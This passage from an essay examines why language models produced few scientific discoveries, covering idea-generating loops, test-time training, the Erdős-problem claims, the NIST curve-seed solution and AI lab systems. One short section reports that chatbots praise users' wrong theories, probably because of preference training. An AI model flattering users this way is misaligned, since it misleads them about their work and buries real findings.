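2. A model looks for a connection that isn't obvious, such as a shared problem or a contradiction.
3. A model acting as a critic scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later draws can combine them with other facts.

The last step lets the loop build combinations of three or more concepts. The loop depends on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to make. It doesn't need anyone to ask about the right pair of concepts, unlike a model summarizing a document.

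The loop would be expensive because nearly every pair is worthless. Gwern guesses, based on the human brain, that background thinking would cost at most about 20 times as much as the ordinary work, and calls this the "daydreaming tax". Few users would pay it for an occasional new idea. Companies might instead run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

Most of the effort would go into checking worthless pairs that the critic had wrongly passed, as an example with invented numbers shows. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in 10 million is valuable, there are 50,000 valuable pairs. Suppose the critic passes 90% of these and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. It then passes 45,000 valuable pairs and about 5 billion worthless ones, so only about one in 111,000 of the pairs it passes is valuable.

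The loop has to try about 11 million pairs to find one real link. At a tenth of a cent each, that costs $11,000. Someone must then check the 111,000 links that the critic passes, which at ten minutes each takes about 18,500 hours, or nine years of full-time work. The critic's error rate therefore matters far more than the cost of generating links, since free generation would save only the $11,000. If the critic wrongly passed one worthless pair in 1,000, the checking would take less than a year. For half the passed links to be real, it could wrongly pass only about one worthless pair in 11 million.

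Three critics would do much better if their mistakes were independent. A worthless link would then have a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three, and about one flagged link in 15 would be real. But copies of one model probably share many mistakes. A weak critic also fills the store with false links, which the loop then combines. Gwern recognizes this danger and asks whether an outside judge should review results before the program saves them.

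Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, tested how good a critic can be by training one on 40,733 proposals for 12 scientific computing tasks, with each proposal's test result. The critic then screened 5,783 new proposals for the same tasks. When it discarded the worse half, it kept 82% of the most useful 5%. Models that were only instructed to judge the proposals, like the critic in Gwern's loop, kept fewer. No critic in this test came near the hypothetical one above, which discards 99% of the pairs and keeps 90% of the good ones. Random pairs may be easier to reject, though, since most are plainly silly, while all of the proposals in this test were at least attempts at the task.

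### What people gain from a break

Gwern cites research on incubation, the effect in which people do better on a problem after putting it aside. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the existing experiments and found a positive effect, which was larger for tasks with many possible answers, such as listing uses for an object, than for puzzles with a single solution.

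Taking a break from a problem has a small effect on how well people solve it. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* gives Sio and Ormerod's average over 117 studies as 0.29 standard deviations. This means a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if breaks had no effect. A later analysis of 92 studies of decisions, in which the break came immediately after people saw the problem, found an effect of 0.22. Sleep may not help more than other breaks. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* reports no benefit on either kind of puzzle, though its participants may not have worked long enough beforehand to get stuck.

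Psychologists also disagree about why breaks help. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* argues that people unconsciously continue an analytic search, which would fit Gwern's idea. But the review *Creativity* points out that people may just relax or forget a misleading first approach. Starting a new conversation lets a model forget a misleading approach without any background process.

The incubation experiments therefore provide very little support for the loop. Researchers gave participants a problem, and a break of minutes or hours slightly improved their answers. The experiments don't test whether idle minds find valuable links between subjects nobody asked about.

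### Attempts to build it

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software engineer Goedecke describes a working version of the loop. The first difficulty was getting random facts, because a model asked for one keeps returning to the same few. Goedecke had to request twenty facts about each discipline in turn and store them in a file. The connections the model made between facts were also vague. Given fungal networks and touch screens, it might suggest touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium" without explaining how they would work. Goedecke also couldn't tell whether ideas in unfamiliar fields were any good.

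The results improved when Goedecke limited the concepts to mechanisms and gave the program a specific problem from a familiar field. It then produced a few promising ideas that were new to Goedecke. But the loop lost what had made it different, because the model was now working on a question somebody had asked.

*DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, a hobby project by zby, tested whether models given the concepts behind Gwern's essay would come up with its daydreaming loop. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from before mid-2025, did. But the person who chose the concepts already knew what idea they should lead to, which removes the hardest part of the search.

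In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tested what each part of a more elaborate loop contributed. Models with only pretraining continued an opening sentence for 4,500 tokens without a task. Inserting a change of subject every few hundred tokens raised a judge's rating of how surprising the text was by 1.2 to 1.4 points out of 10. A critic inside the loop and a memory that lasted across interruptions added nothing. Some of the apparent connections were false, because the models were copying their own earlier passages and the judge didn't notice. On the bin-packing problem used in FunSearch, interruptions produced three to four times as many valid, distinct programs, but the best program was no better.

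Xu and colleagues found something similar when they hid part of the task description from models that were proposing ideas. They scored each idea as

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

where p is the chance that the model would produce the same idea again, u is how well the idea worked when tested, and v is how strongly existing knowledge suggested that it would work. With less information, the average score for non-obviousness (1 − v) rose from 0.61 to 0.71. The usefulness of the top 1% of ideas rose from 0.52 to 0.57, which is within the margin of error. Adding both the shortened descriptions and the trained critic to an existing discovery system did improve its results on five tasks, from gene expression to brain activity. That critic had learned from thousands of real test results, which nobody has for random pairs of concepts.

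### Training on a single problem

A direct way to test whether fixed weights hold models back is to let the weights change. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., January 2026) presented TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on the one problem it is trying to solve. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. At each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights before the next step. A run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500.

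Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average attempt, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)),

where R is its score and β sets how strongly training favors the best. Training makes an attempt more likely if its weight is above 1 and less likely if it is below. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training compares them with the average, 2, and leaves the middle attempt alone. With β = 2 the weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so training discourages the middle attempt as well.

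The system also builds on earlier solutions. It favors those that have led to high scores and gives a bonus to those it has rarely built on.

TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's result in a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, about how evenly one can split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets. It lowered the upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's on the best human result. It also wrote a program for a calculation used in protein folding that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, while the best human entry in a competition took 1,371. Its programs would have won two past programming contests, and it beat the standard method on a benchmark for cleaning up measurements of single cells. It did not beat the best known results on a second chip-programming task and on one of two related inequalities.

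Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran the protein-folding task with parts of the system switched off. These are the fastest times, in microseconds:

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updated weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Updating the weights alone achieved almost nothing. Saving earlier solutions made the largest difference, and when the system did both, it went from slower than the best human to faster. These results come from one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

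Like FunSearch, TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually, so it can't yet search for proofs. It also trains the model to solve one problem, with no aim of making it better at others, so it isn't the learner Patel wanted. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tried this method on machine-learning research, suggests that even on one problem, agents improve only on the cases they can see unless those cases are varied enough.

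### Notes instead of new weights

By October 2026 there was evidence that a model could get much of the same benefit from notes. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the training in TTT-Discover and a similar system with two sets of notes and left the rest unchanged. One set records practical lessons, such as what makes programs crash, and the other records ideas that raised a score, so the model can try them on other solutions. The model writes the notes itself, and its weights never change.

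The version with notes scored better on all five mathematical tasks, but most of the differences were tiny, such as 0.380862 against 0.380876 on the Erdős problem. Liu and colleagues also took the scores for trained models from the original papers instead of repeating those runs. The reduction in computation is clearer, with notes needing 83% to 85% less than training on the three tasks where they measured it. Combining notes with training gave worse results than notes alone on both tasks they tried.

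Training still helped in another experiment that month. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a small model suggested changes and a larger one with fixed weights wrote the programs. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, the system scored 84.85 with both models' weights fixed and 91.89 when the small model was trained on the results. The best human solution scored 89.10. On the protein-folding task, training made the best program only 2.5% faster.

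Their comparison also includes SimpleTES, the discovery system that Xu's group had extended. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes it as designed to keep no memory between runs. With a smaller model, SimpleTES beat TTT-Discover on a production-planning contest but lost on a statistics program. Changing the weights is evidently one useful method among several.

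Notes may also help a model use published research. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) compares a system that works through a field's papers in stages with one that gets them all in a single prompt. Later papers matched 5.8% of the staged system's hypotheses and 3.0% of the single-prompt system's, and the staged system used about an eleventh as many tokens. A language model judged the matches, and a match means that human researchers had the idea too.

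Companies now sell note-keeping as a feature. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process called dreaming, in which a program reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and successful methods, and reorganizes the agent's notes. The legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in tests, though the announcement doesn't describe the comparison. Dreaming comes close to the on-the-job learning that Patel found lacking in 2025, but it resembles the saxophone students' written instructions more than practice. Despite its name, it doesn't pair distant facts in search of new ideas.

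### Lasting learning or longer reasoning

The models that proved open conjectures in 2026 still lacked continual learning, as the models of 2023 had, so continual learning can't explain why only the later ones succeeded. The later models differed in their training before release and in how much work they could do on one problem.

Researchers call the second change test-time scaling. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it as spending more computation on an answer while the weights stay fixed, with an improvement that lasts only for that run. Sometimes more attempts are enough. On the Erdős problem, 25,600 separate attempts by gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's bound without any training or saved solutions. On the protein-folding task, the same number of separate attempts fell far short of the human record. That task required the system to keep track of what it had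 already found, but only until it had solved the problem.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that training models on verifiable outcomes is "doomed" if AI that can learn like a human is close. The next year's mathematical results came without such AI, which suggests that companies didn't need it for problems that were already posed and had answers that could be reliably checked.

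Lasting learning may matter more for research taste and for making connections nobody asked for. A scientist's years in one field affect what seems odd or promising in the next, often in ways the scientist couldn't write down. An agent's notes help only if something prompts it to look up the right one, and a model that doesn't connect two papers it has read may not connect two of its notes either. One could test this by updating a model's weights throughout a year of work in a single field, then comparing the questions it raises with those of a fresh copy that has only the notes.

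## Late 2025 onwards: Discoveries nobody asked for or nobody noticed

The explanations so far assume that models had made almost no discoveries. In 2023, Alex Tabarrok quipped that they had made discoveries, but "we just haven't asked them". By February 2025, when he expressed doubts about this in Marginal Revolution, people had spent two more years asking models about nearly everything.

The quip can't be literally true, because an answer doesn't exist until a model writes it. A more reasonable version is that models could have made discoveries if somebody had set them to work on it. Goedecke noted in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that developers had built many scaffolds for writing code but had hardly explored scaffolds for having ideas. Goedecke also saw a problem with this explanation, because nothing stopped models from doing mathematics on their own, and they hadn't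 produced interesting results there either.

Someone could test this version by giving a model from 2023 or 2024 the tasks and tools that newer models get. If it made discoveries, that would show it had the ability all along. FunSearch is a partial example, since its language model had found nothing comparable before researchers attached a scoring program.

Some discoveries may also be missing from the record because users didn't recognize them when a model produced them. A company could look for such cases by searching old conversations for claims that scientists later published and confirmed. It would also have to count the claims that turned out to be wrong, to allow for lucky guesses.

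A scientist may also have used a model's idea without giving it credit. Dated conversations could show who had the idea first, but RAND expects credit to be hard to assign when researchers pass ideas back and forth with a model. Some scientists won't know there is anything to report, like the chemist in the rumor Demski heard, who assumed the model had copied its suggestion from somewhere.

Finally, a company may keep a discovery secret, sometimes only until it publishes. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, about an attack on it in June and published the attack in late July. Secrecy could hide what unreleased models have done, but it can't explain much about 2023, because Patel's question was about models that anyone could use, and most users had no reason to hide a discovery.

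### Ten problems that were already solved

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced what sounded like a series of discoveries, made by using GPT-5 to work through a website that lists about 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the first post was modest. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

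Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Bloom lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, which doesn't mean that none exists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post came down and OpenAI staff apologized, as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

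The searches themselves were impressive because the papers were hard to find, as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains. Problem 339, for example, comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. Bloom's numbering began in 2024, so searching for "Problem 339" won't turn up an older solution. A mathematician would have to follow long chains of references or guess which words another author had used. The researchers could instead give GPT-5 the problem statement, and automated tools let them do this for many problems at once.

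In each of these ten cases, GPT-5 linked a problem to a paper that solved it, a connection missing from Bloom's list, but it proved no new theorem. This resembles Swanson's recovery of Vosgerau's forgotten report on magnesium and migraine. It also supports the "nobody asked" argument as far as search is concerned, because the answers were already in print and GPT-5 found them once somebody asked it the questions in bulk. Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". According to The Decoder, Terence Tao saw such time-saving work as AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

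The same confusion arose when models began writing their own proofs. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and a program then translated the proofs into Lean, which can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that one of the problems, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

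### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 Claude solved a puzzle that people had worked on for years. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the internet, and its most common curves come from a US standard adopted in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a number, or seed, for each curve. A hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turned the seed into part of the curve's equation. The NSA couldn't control the hash function's output, but it could have tried seeds until it got a curve with a secret weakness. The agency never explained where the seeds came from.

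According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas had forgotten the exact words. Weis's 2019 records request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, asked NIST, the US standards agency, for any documents about how the curves were chosen. In 2023, after Solinas died, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the sentences.

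An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Claude solved it in under half an hour. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes the steps:

1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator in a 1990s programming library, and wrote a program to look for signs of one.
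2. In some seeds, every block of 32 bits began with a zero. This had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident, but it fits a generator called lrand48, which produces 31 bits at a time.
3. The seeds for the best-known curves contained less of each output, so Claude used a standard mathematical method to reconstruct the generator's internal state.
4. Claude ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which turned out to be the time on the computer's clock.

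The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used elliptic curves, came from a run that started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes rewriting the procedure to check the result. The NSA skipped about half of the usable seeds, and nobody has worked out why. Even so, Valsorda calculates that choosing among clock times and usable seeds would have given the agency only about a billion options, far too few for the kind of backdoor critics had described.

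People had been asking about the seeds for years, with money on offer, but most had asked which sentence Solinas hashed. Anthropic employees had also tried the joke theory earlier and got nowhere. People lacked the right guess about where to look, not the computing power. Trying 7,000 seeds from every second of 1997 and 1998 takes about 9 trillion random numbers, which a good desktop computer can generate within a day. Weis, who had filed the 2019 request, was on the Anthropic team that claimed the bounty.

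It is less clear what the case shows about models. Claude could evidently do this once somebody asked, but an older model might have been able to do it too. Giving the same prompt to models from 2024 and 2025 would help settle that. Adding the joke to the prompt would show whether Claude succeeded partly because nobody had misdirected it. Somebody had also posed the problem, so Claude didn't make the connection unasked.

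### When asking once isn't enough

Anthropic's other cryptographic work in 2026 suggests that models had become much more capable. The company says that within a year they went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

But how people asked also mattered. A researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude replied that this was impossible because so many people had already studied AES. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, each insisting on a hard and publishable result. Claude eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though it targets a weakened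 version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten and doesn't threaten the full cipher.

The work cost roughly $100,000. Someone who asked once and accepted the first answer would have concluded that Claude couldn't do it. So "nobody asked" has to include cases where nobody kept asking or paid for enough attempts.

Claude nearly discarded the key idea behind its attack on HAWK. Two copies of Claude looked into the idea, and one rejected it as unworkable, but the other kept going and found a way to use it. People can also miss a result if checking it takes too long. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

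### Breakthroughs that aren't real

The opposite mistake is to count discoveries that never happened. Some people finish long chatbot conversations convinced that they have made a scientific breakthrough, when their theory is wrong or meaningless. Training on human preferences probably contributes to this, because people tend to like answers that praise their ideas.

A chatbot's praise is weak evidence. If a chatbot praises half of all wrong theories, its praise can at most double the odds that a theory is right, and the odds for a new theory of physics start out tiny. Passing a test that the theory could have failed, such as predicting data that neither the user nor the model has seen, is better evidence. Wrong theories that chatbots have praised also make real discoveries easier to miss, since a busy scientist who has received fifty of them may not open the next theory that arrives.

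Real discoveries can also mislead people who hear only about the successes. In early 2026 Tao told Patel that AI had helped solve about 50 Erdős problems, which looked amazing on social media. But in systematic studies, an AI tool's success rate on any given problem was perhaps 1% or 2%. At 1.5%, a company that tried 600 problems would solve nine, and could announce those without mentioning the other 591.

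One such study supports Tao's estimate. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and human experts judged the results. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Aletheia found solutions to 13 of them, or 1.9%. Five seemed to be new, and the other eight already existed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits the study with solving only four open problems.

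The successful proofs are still correct, but anyone estimating a model's chance of solving a different problem, or the cost of a success, also needs to know about the failures. Tao wanted standard sets of problems so that people wouldn't have to rely on companies that publish only their successes. The 1% to 2% figure is out of date, since models solved much harder problems later that year, but calculating a success rate still requires counting the failures.

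Tao's account also gives some support to the "nobody asked" argument. Almost all of the 50 problems had hardly any literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result, much like the connections Patel had asked about in 2023. People could probably have found many of these solutions if they had spent more time looking.

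### Letting models choose what to report

A few projects let models choose their own questions. AutoMath, a publicly available program, searches for open problems, picks some to attempt, keeps a record of its attempts and passes promising results on for checking. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) presents one of its results, about networks in which every pair of points is joined by a red or a blue line. Any such network with 37 points contains either eight red triangles that all share a side or ten blue triangles that all share a side, but some networks with 36 points contain neither. A single proof doesn't show how often AutoMath succeeds, but its record of attempts could.

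*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes a system that chooses and revises its own intermediate questions. Given nine already-solved Erdős problems, it produced alternative proofs, extensions and new conjectures. A variant of one problem led to a theorem about the gaps between prime numbers. Nobody had requested that theorem, but someone had chosen the starting problem and told the system to explore.

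Kanke's test of research taste comes closer to measuring a hit rate, because 18% of the experiments models proposed met all of the judges' criteria. But Kanke had told the models to propose experiments.

None of these projects measures how often a model mentions a valuable link during an unrelated task, as in the example of the blood-pressure drug and hearing loss. Measuring that would take a very large study. Suppose one in every 100,000 conversations contained a real discovery that the user hadn't asked for. Someone who checked 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding none, while a company with 100 million conversations a day would have 1,000 discoveries in them daily. To find them, the company would have to pick out every new claim that users hadn't asked for and then test the plausible ones, many of them in a laboratory.

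## 2025 and 2026: Sciences that need experiments

Another explanation for the missing discoveries is that language models couldn't do experiments. A biologist who thinks a drug prevents scarring can test it on liver cells, and has to change or drop the idea if they scar anyway. A model trained on text can only compare its idea with published results, which come from experiments designed to answer other people's questions. Researchers also publish fewer of their failures than their successes, so the text contains little about plausible ideas that they tried and abandoned.

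Lack of access to a laboratory can't fully explain why models made few discoveries. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome without entering a laboratory, and a model could have done the same. But it took a trial on patients to provide evidence for his proposal, and a model's proposal would have needed one too.

### When thinking can replace data

Cunningham questions the common claim that AI will always need new experiments to create knowledge. If a problem has a simple hidden structure, thinking harder about the existing data can help; otherwise, only more measurement will.

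Suppose a crop's yield depends on 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to add a certain mineral. If each choice changes the yield by a fixed amount regardless of the others, 21 accurate measurements are enough to predict the yield of all 1,048,576 combinations. If no combination's yield can be predicted from the others, a farmer has to test them all. Cunningham thinks many subjects that looked like the second case turned out to be closer to the first.

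In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the repeating pattern in the elements' properties to predict an unknown metal with a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimeter. Four years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the metal, gallium, and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev, who had never seen gallium, wrote that this figure was probably wrong. Lecoq de Boisbaudran then measured a purer sample and got 5.9.

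But nothing in the same table suggested that argon existed, though it makes up almost 1% of the air. Lord Rayleigh came across it in the 1890s when he found that nitrogen taken from air was about half a percent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals. Once he and William Ramsay had isolated argon, Ramsay used the table's pattern to predict another gas between helium and argon, and found neon in 1898.

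A language model can get stuck in the same way as chemists before the discovery of argon. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to find the law behind an artificial system with three variables by choosing what to measure. When early measurements missed a narrow peak in the law, a smooth curve fitted all the data, and two sensible habits worked against finding the peak. A preference for simple equations counted against adding a peak to the curve. Taking measurements where rival equations disagreed didn't help either, because the leading equations all made the same predictions in the unmeasured gap.

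Sonnet 5.5 found the true law in all ten trials in which it measured at least three points in the hidden region. So the model could correct itself once the data contradicted its theory, but it often had no reason to measure there. The suggested remedy is to spread early measurements across wide gaps, even where every current theory makes the same prediction.

Real observations are harder to interpret. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether agents could work out the mechanism behind a set of scientific observations. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with added scientific instructions, scored about 23 points below the reference explanations on easy tasks and 32 points below on hard ones. For two cheaper models, such instructions cut working time by 10% to 18% but didn't consistently improve the explanations. The agents were given the observations, which suggests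 that a lack of data wasn't their only limitation.

### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google announced an AI co-scientist, a scaffold that runs several copies of its Gemini 2.0 model in different roles. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes how one agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them in a tournament with Elo ratings, as in chess. Another agent combines or reworks the best ones, and the cycle repeats. The tournament involves no experiments, so a hypothesis can earn a high rating from the model's own reviews and still be false.

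The best-known test came from a team at Imperial College London led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa. They study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. To travel, this DNA needs a shell like that of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The shell's head holds the DNA, and its tail injects it. A phage's tail usually fits only one species or strain of bacteria, yet researchers had found identical cf-PICIs in many species.

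The London team had worked out why. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails. The heads leave the cell and attach to tails from many different phages, and each kind of tail gives access to a different host. Before the team published this, they asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs spread between species. After two days it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was that the heads interact with the tails of a wide range of phages. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had had access to his computer, which it had not.

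The main objection is that the team's earlier work contained much of the answer. Their 2023 paper, which the co-scientist received, described how these elements steal phage tails. At that time the team thought the elements could only use tails from phages infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that the heads could pick up tails outside it. A commenter in Demski's LessWrong thread suspected that the London team had given the system many clues, whereas *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes the background information as minimal.

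Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) points out that the team had withheld the new results because of a pending patent, so the system couldn't have read them. But this doesn't answer the objection about the 2023 paper. Someone who knows that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and has to explain how they reach many species, might well guess that they take them from many phages.

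But the guess can't have been obvious, because the 2023 paper assumed something else. Other leading models also failed to produce the right hypothesis when the team gave them the question. I would count it as a real but short step from known facts, much closer to Swanson's work on fish oil than to a new measurement.

Commenters in Demski's thread raised two other doubts. The first, that one of five hypotheses was likely to resemble the known answer, is weak because the match was the system's first choice. The second was that people had picked a problem they knew had a satisfying solution. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* confirms that the team deliberately chose a question they had already explored. One success on such a question doesn't show how often the system's first choice would be right on an open question.

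Comparing two days with most of a decade is also misleading, because the team spent much of those years on experiments. They said they would still have needed the experiments if they'd had the AI from the start, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. The mechanism has good experimental support, but all of it comes from the London group.

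### Drugs for a scarred liver

In a second test, the co-scientist made a prediction whose outcome nobody knew. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He wrote a single prompt that told the co-scientist to consider chemical changes that affect gene activity. The prompt also specified the laboratory method, which used organoids, small clumps of human liver cells. The co-scientist suggested three classes of drug. Peltz chose two other targets because the literature supported them better.

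Two of the co-scientist's three classes strongly reduced scarring in the organoids, and neither of Peltz's choices did. One of the successful drugs, the cancer drug vorinostat, also seemed to help healthy liver cells grow. These results are encouraging but prove little about who chooses better, because if exactly two of the five options work, both would be among the co-scientist's three 30% of the time by chance.

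Vorinostat wasn't an entirely new idea either. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned the drug and two had tested it directly. The co-scientist had picked out a neglected possibility, much as Swanson did with magnesium for migraine. The new data came from organoids, not patients, and were produced by Peltz's laboratory, which worked with Google on the study. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis worth testing for a broader discovery, and vorinostat is still such a hypothesis.

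### Robin and Kosmos

The co-scientist was used only before the experiments began. Robin, which the nonprofit research organization FutureHouse announced in May 2025, also used results from the experiments it proposed. It combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyze data, so it can propose an experiment, interpret the results and revise its hypothesis.

FutureHouse set Robin to work on the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested some of these drugs on cells. Robin analyzed the results and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin also proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells, and the data pointed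 to a gene that helps cells export fats.

Robin's finding came partly from combining known facts and partly from new data. Researchers had already studied drugs of the same type as ripasudil in retinal cells, and the new data guided Robin's later suggestions. People chose the disease and did all the laboratory work. FutureHouse's evidence came from its own tests on cells, which can't show whether ripasudil would protect people's sight.

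Its successor Kosmos, from November 2025, works from a dataset and a goal supplied by a scientist, and doesn't direct experiments. It spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code. The developers highlighted seven findings, in fields from brain science to materials. Three matched results that people had already obtained but Kosmos hadn't read during the run. The developers presented the other four as new.

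The three matches are a kind of independent confirmation, because people had reached the same conclusions separately. The four new findings lacked that support, since they came from new analysis of data that people had collected. Outside scientists checked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79% accurate. They rated about 86% of the statements about data analysis as accurate, but only 58% of those that combined and interpreted the evidence, which is the part of the work closest to making a discovery.

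### Models that direct laboratories

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories, reported an experiment that used GPT-5 to lower the cost of making proteins with machinery extracted from cells, instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of ingredient mixtures, robots tested them and sent the results directly back, and GPT-5 used those results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best one cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%.

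This result depended on new data, since no paper listed the yields of those mixtures. The method resembles AlphaEvolve's searches, with a robot in place of the scoring program. People chose the goal, prepared the materials and improved the laboratory procedures. The two companies took the measurements themselves and tested one protein, so the recipe may save less on other proteins.

Few experiments suit this arrangement so well. The biomedical data scientist James Zou, who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories are also expensive. Google DeepMind is investing in them but acknowledges that they suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

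Of the biological and chemical findings these systems made in 2026, a language model deserves substantial credit for only one, the cheaper protein recipe. None qualifies if a finding must also explain something about nature and be confirmed by an independent laboratory. Journal papers on the co-scientist and Robin appeared in 2026, but their findings described above date from 2025 or earlier. Hall likewise reports that AI hasn't accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much as mathematics.

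### More hypotheses than experiments

If experiments are now the main limit, scientists who use AI should be accumulating ideas they can't test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the past two years the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage, such as doing experiments or collecting data.

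These answers fit the experimental explanation, but they don't show how many discoveries the backlog contains. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. A laboratory's backlog can grow because AI supplies good ideas faster than anyone can test them, or because it supplies weak ones that nobody has discarded. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google, which has an interest in the research, paid for much of it.

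Only about a quarter of the scientists said their main constraint was physical experiments or data collection, though the share rose to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. AI saved the scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, but almost half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work. Checking can mean reading a proof in mathematics, but in biology it may mean doing an experiment.

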